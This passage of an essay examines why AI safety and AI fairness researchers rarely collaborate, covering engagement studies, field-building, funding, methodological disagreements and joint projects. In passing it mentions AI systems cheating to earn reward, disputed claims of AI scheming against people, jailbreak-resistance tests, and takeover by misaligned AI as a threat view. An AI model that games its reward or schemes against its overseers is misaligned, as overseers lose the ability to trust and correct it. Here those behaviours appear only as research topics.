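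Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Co-authorship also doesn't measure who reads or talks to whom. And they didn't compare safety and fairness with any other pair of specialties. Computer vision and encryption researchers probably don't write many papers together either, and that isn't considered a sign of a schism.

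### How often researchers discuss the other field

Researchers can argue with another field without coauthoring papers with anyone in it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who wrote about accumulative risk, searched 3,555 papers for such arguments. They included every paper from FAccT and AIES, another conference on AI ethics, since both began in 2018, and about as many safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

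For the revised version of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. The engagement score reflects how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and the integration score reflects how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. The researchers treated 3 and 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups, leaving out 19 whose full text they couldn't get.

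| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

The term "disengagement" sounds more hostile than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score means only that a paper hardly discusses the other field. Someone writing about how a robot might cheat to earn its reward has no particular reason to bring up loan applications. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field.

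Ethics papers are four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Deborah Raji and her co-authors, for example, argue that people who fear losing control of AI assume that it works. But only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers confronted the other field in more than seven years.

Those small numbers are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves and calculating Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They got 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. Where their scores differed from the model's, they then read its explanations and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The earlier figures are the better test because the revised scores were no longer independent of the model.

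The researchers checked only 100 papers from the large disengaged group. If the model misclassified just 5% of that group, the true number of papers in the other three groups would be double the reported number. More than 90% of all papers would still be disengaged, so the main finding is much more reliable than the split between bridging and confrontation.

Fewer than one paper in a hundred attacks the other field, so the public quarrel doesn't reflect most researchers' work. The two communities mostly leave each other alone. The low rate doesn't show that they like each other, because reviewers discourage open hostility in papers and the study excludes social media and web forums, where people are ruder.

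Researchers from the two fields engage with each other more over what AI should aim for than over engineering. About 30% of both the bridging and the confronting papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A bridging paper might use a safety technique for training a model on human preferences and discuss whose preferences to use. A confronting paper might argue that the conflicting values of many people can't be combined into a single target. None of the 91 bridging and confronting papers deals with making systems robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

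### How AI safety built its own institutions

The two communities rarely work together partly because of how AI safety research grew. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The paper traces how members spread their ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions.

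One account describes an imagined computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a campus group that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on online forums, and none of this requires her to meet a fairness researcher.

Money made the community grow faster. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for many such projects through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his company went bankrupt later that year. Shazeda Ahmed said in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that some computer science professors used the fund's grants to take a semester off teaching without asking what ideas motivated the funding. She had thought the community might fall apart after the bankruptcy,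 but it grew.

Ahmed is most critical of the AI safety community's standards of evidence. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said members post research on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it because the subject seems urgent. The community also has its own foundations, think tanks and polling organizations, which supply journalists and officials with figures on how many people fear AI. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum members advise each other to play down their links to effective altruism.

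More recent reporting supports much of this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers must win "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment for a living isn't enough. Transformer also reports that Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for powerful AI. The publication discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which makes its criticism of the field more credible.

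Safety researchers had reasons for working separately. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in his field is "like three years in the rest of the world". Krueger heard a less flattering reason when he asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

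Insularity has also made some of the research worse. Specialists in language processing complained to each other that newcomers from AI safety kept reinventing existing methods. Another group of scientists warned that a small circle of authors might be reading too much into signs that AI systems scheme against people, as researchers did 50 years ago when they thought they had taught apes language.

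Ahmed isn't a neutral observer, since she used to work at the AI Now Institute. She also deliberately left the fairness community out of her study, so it can't show that safety researchers are more insular than fairness researchers. The study may also make safety researchers look more uniform than they are. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found that they disagreed with standard views more than its author had expected. One such view is that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

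Ahmed's own paper came out of a rather similar process. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue it appeared in, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's work. She and her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, had gathered papers about power in AI that were hard to get published. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had found some of them too negative about the computing community. Researchers on both sides have thus created their own outlets after mainstream computer scientists turned them away. That is understandable, but it leaves the two communities with fewer places to meet and different ideas of what counts as good evidence.

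### Differences over method

These ideas about evidence matter even to people who want to cooperate. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited most of them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring the two communities together.

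The participants rated how serious and how imminent four risks were, including biased decisions and human extinction. Technical and social researchers gave similar answers. Governance specialists thought the risks were more imminent, but the groups didn't differ on severity. These results are surprising given the two communities' public statements. But people who attend a joint conference are probably friendlier to the other side than most, so the results may not hold for those who don't attend.

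The participants disagreed more about how to study the risks. Technical researchers valued research with human subjects less than social researchers did and collaborated across disciplines less than any other group. One technical researcher suspected that interviews and similar evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A social researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale dismiss a study of ten people, even though asking ten people the right questions can teach you a lot.

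Cost also discourages research that involves people. After losing a grant, one participant couldn't run a planned $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about improving test scores described hiding the social questions that interested the student inside what looked like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman."

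Both communities include technical researchers, and many fairness papers are full of mathematics, so this survey doesn't compare safety with fairness directly. But the field that relies more on interviews and fieldwork will find it harder to recruit collaborators who distrust those methods, even if everyone agrees about the dangers.

### Attempts at joint work

Some researchers have tried to close the gap by widening what "safety" means. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it, could limit both current and future dangers. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams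 that dealt with harms from existing products.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that it includes any project aimed at reducing harm from AI, such as testing facial analysis software on darker-skinned women. They argue that this view doesn't fit how safety researchers and their organizations often talk about the field. A wider definition would help fairness researchers apply for safety grants, but it wouldn't settle how funders should divide the money.

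The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the most prominent joint project. The January 2025 edition had contributors who disagree in public about extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as Raji, Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, who are all prominent in fairness research.

The 2025 edition has a section on bias and others on privacy and jobs, so Roytburg and Miller are too harsh when they complain that such reports have largely neglected bias and fairness. Bo and colleagues note that the report also calls for better records of harm from deepfakes. But it covers only general-purpose AI, such as language models. Much of the harm that fairness researchers have documented comes from simpler programs that score welfare claims or flag unemployment fraud, and a report with this scope will leave those programs out, whoever contributes to it.

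The IASEAI conferences have had mixed results. Roytburg and Miller praise the association but note that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. Participants in Bo's survey liked the idea of the conference but found that it leaned toward safety. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another that the attempts to bridge the two communities "didn't quite work this year".

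Roytburg and Miller want joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared tests, which a model might pass only if it resists jailbreaking and treats different groups fairly.

A shared test would be useful because fixing one problem can make another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models biased them against marginalized groups. A team that measured only toxicity would report that these methods had succeeded. They also cite a proof that training a system to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be only one of these.

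Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the best opportunity for the two communities to work together is in checking whether tests of AI measure what they are supposed to. About three-quarters of the papers in the three smaller groups, which include papers from both fields, raise questions of this kind. A fairness researcher may find that a benchmark doesn't clearly define what it measures, and a safety researcher may find that a tool for detecting truthfulness in a model only detects the word "not". They can help each other without taking a position on extinction. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, sorted the papers behind the three-quarters figure, and nobody independently checked the results, so the exact share is unreliable.

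### The case for staying apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two communities work on shared problems without merging or adopting a single worldview. They accept that separate groups can pursue ideas that a joint project would weaken, and that open confrontation can reveal whose evidence people take seriously and who pays for it. In some disagreements, one side can also get what it wants only if the other doesn't.

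Burrell makes a stronger case for keeping a distance. People who hope for superintelligence sometimes ask critics for their own grand vision of the future, but she told Hendrix, "We don't want to debate on those terms." Like Gebru, she would rather engineers build tools for particular tasks, such as diagnosing a disease. On this view, a fairness researcher who helps make a giant general-purpose model safer is helping a company sell something it shouldn't have built.

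This position is consistent, but it has a drawback. More than a billion people already use AI, and many of them use general-purpose models. Someone who thinks companies should never have built these models can still test them and publish the results, just as an opponent of nuclear power can inspect a reactor.

Unequal funding is a more practical objection. If safety donors pay for a joint institute, fairness researchers may find themselves working on someone else's project. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human subjects to a study to make it look more valid. A safety lab could use a fairness researcher's name in the same way. Mixed review panels wouldn't prevent this if one side still chose the questions and paid the salaries. Separate funding for each partner would help more, because a partner who could leave without losing funding would be freer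 to object.

Safety researchers have their own reasons for not collaborating. Those who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to spend months learning another field's vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller also say engineers often complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to turn into code. That is sometimes true, but fairness researchers have also produced some exact measurements. The error rates in the Gender Shades study gave engineers at Microsoft and IBM a clear target.
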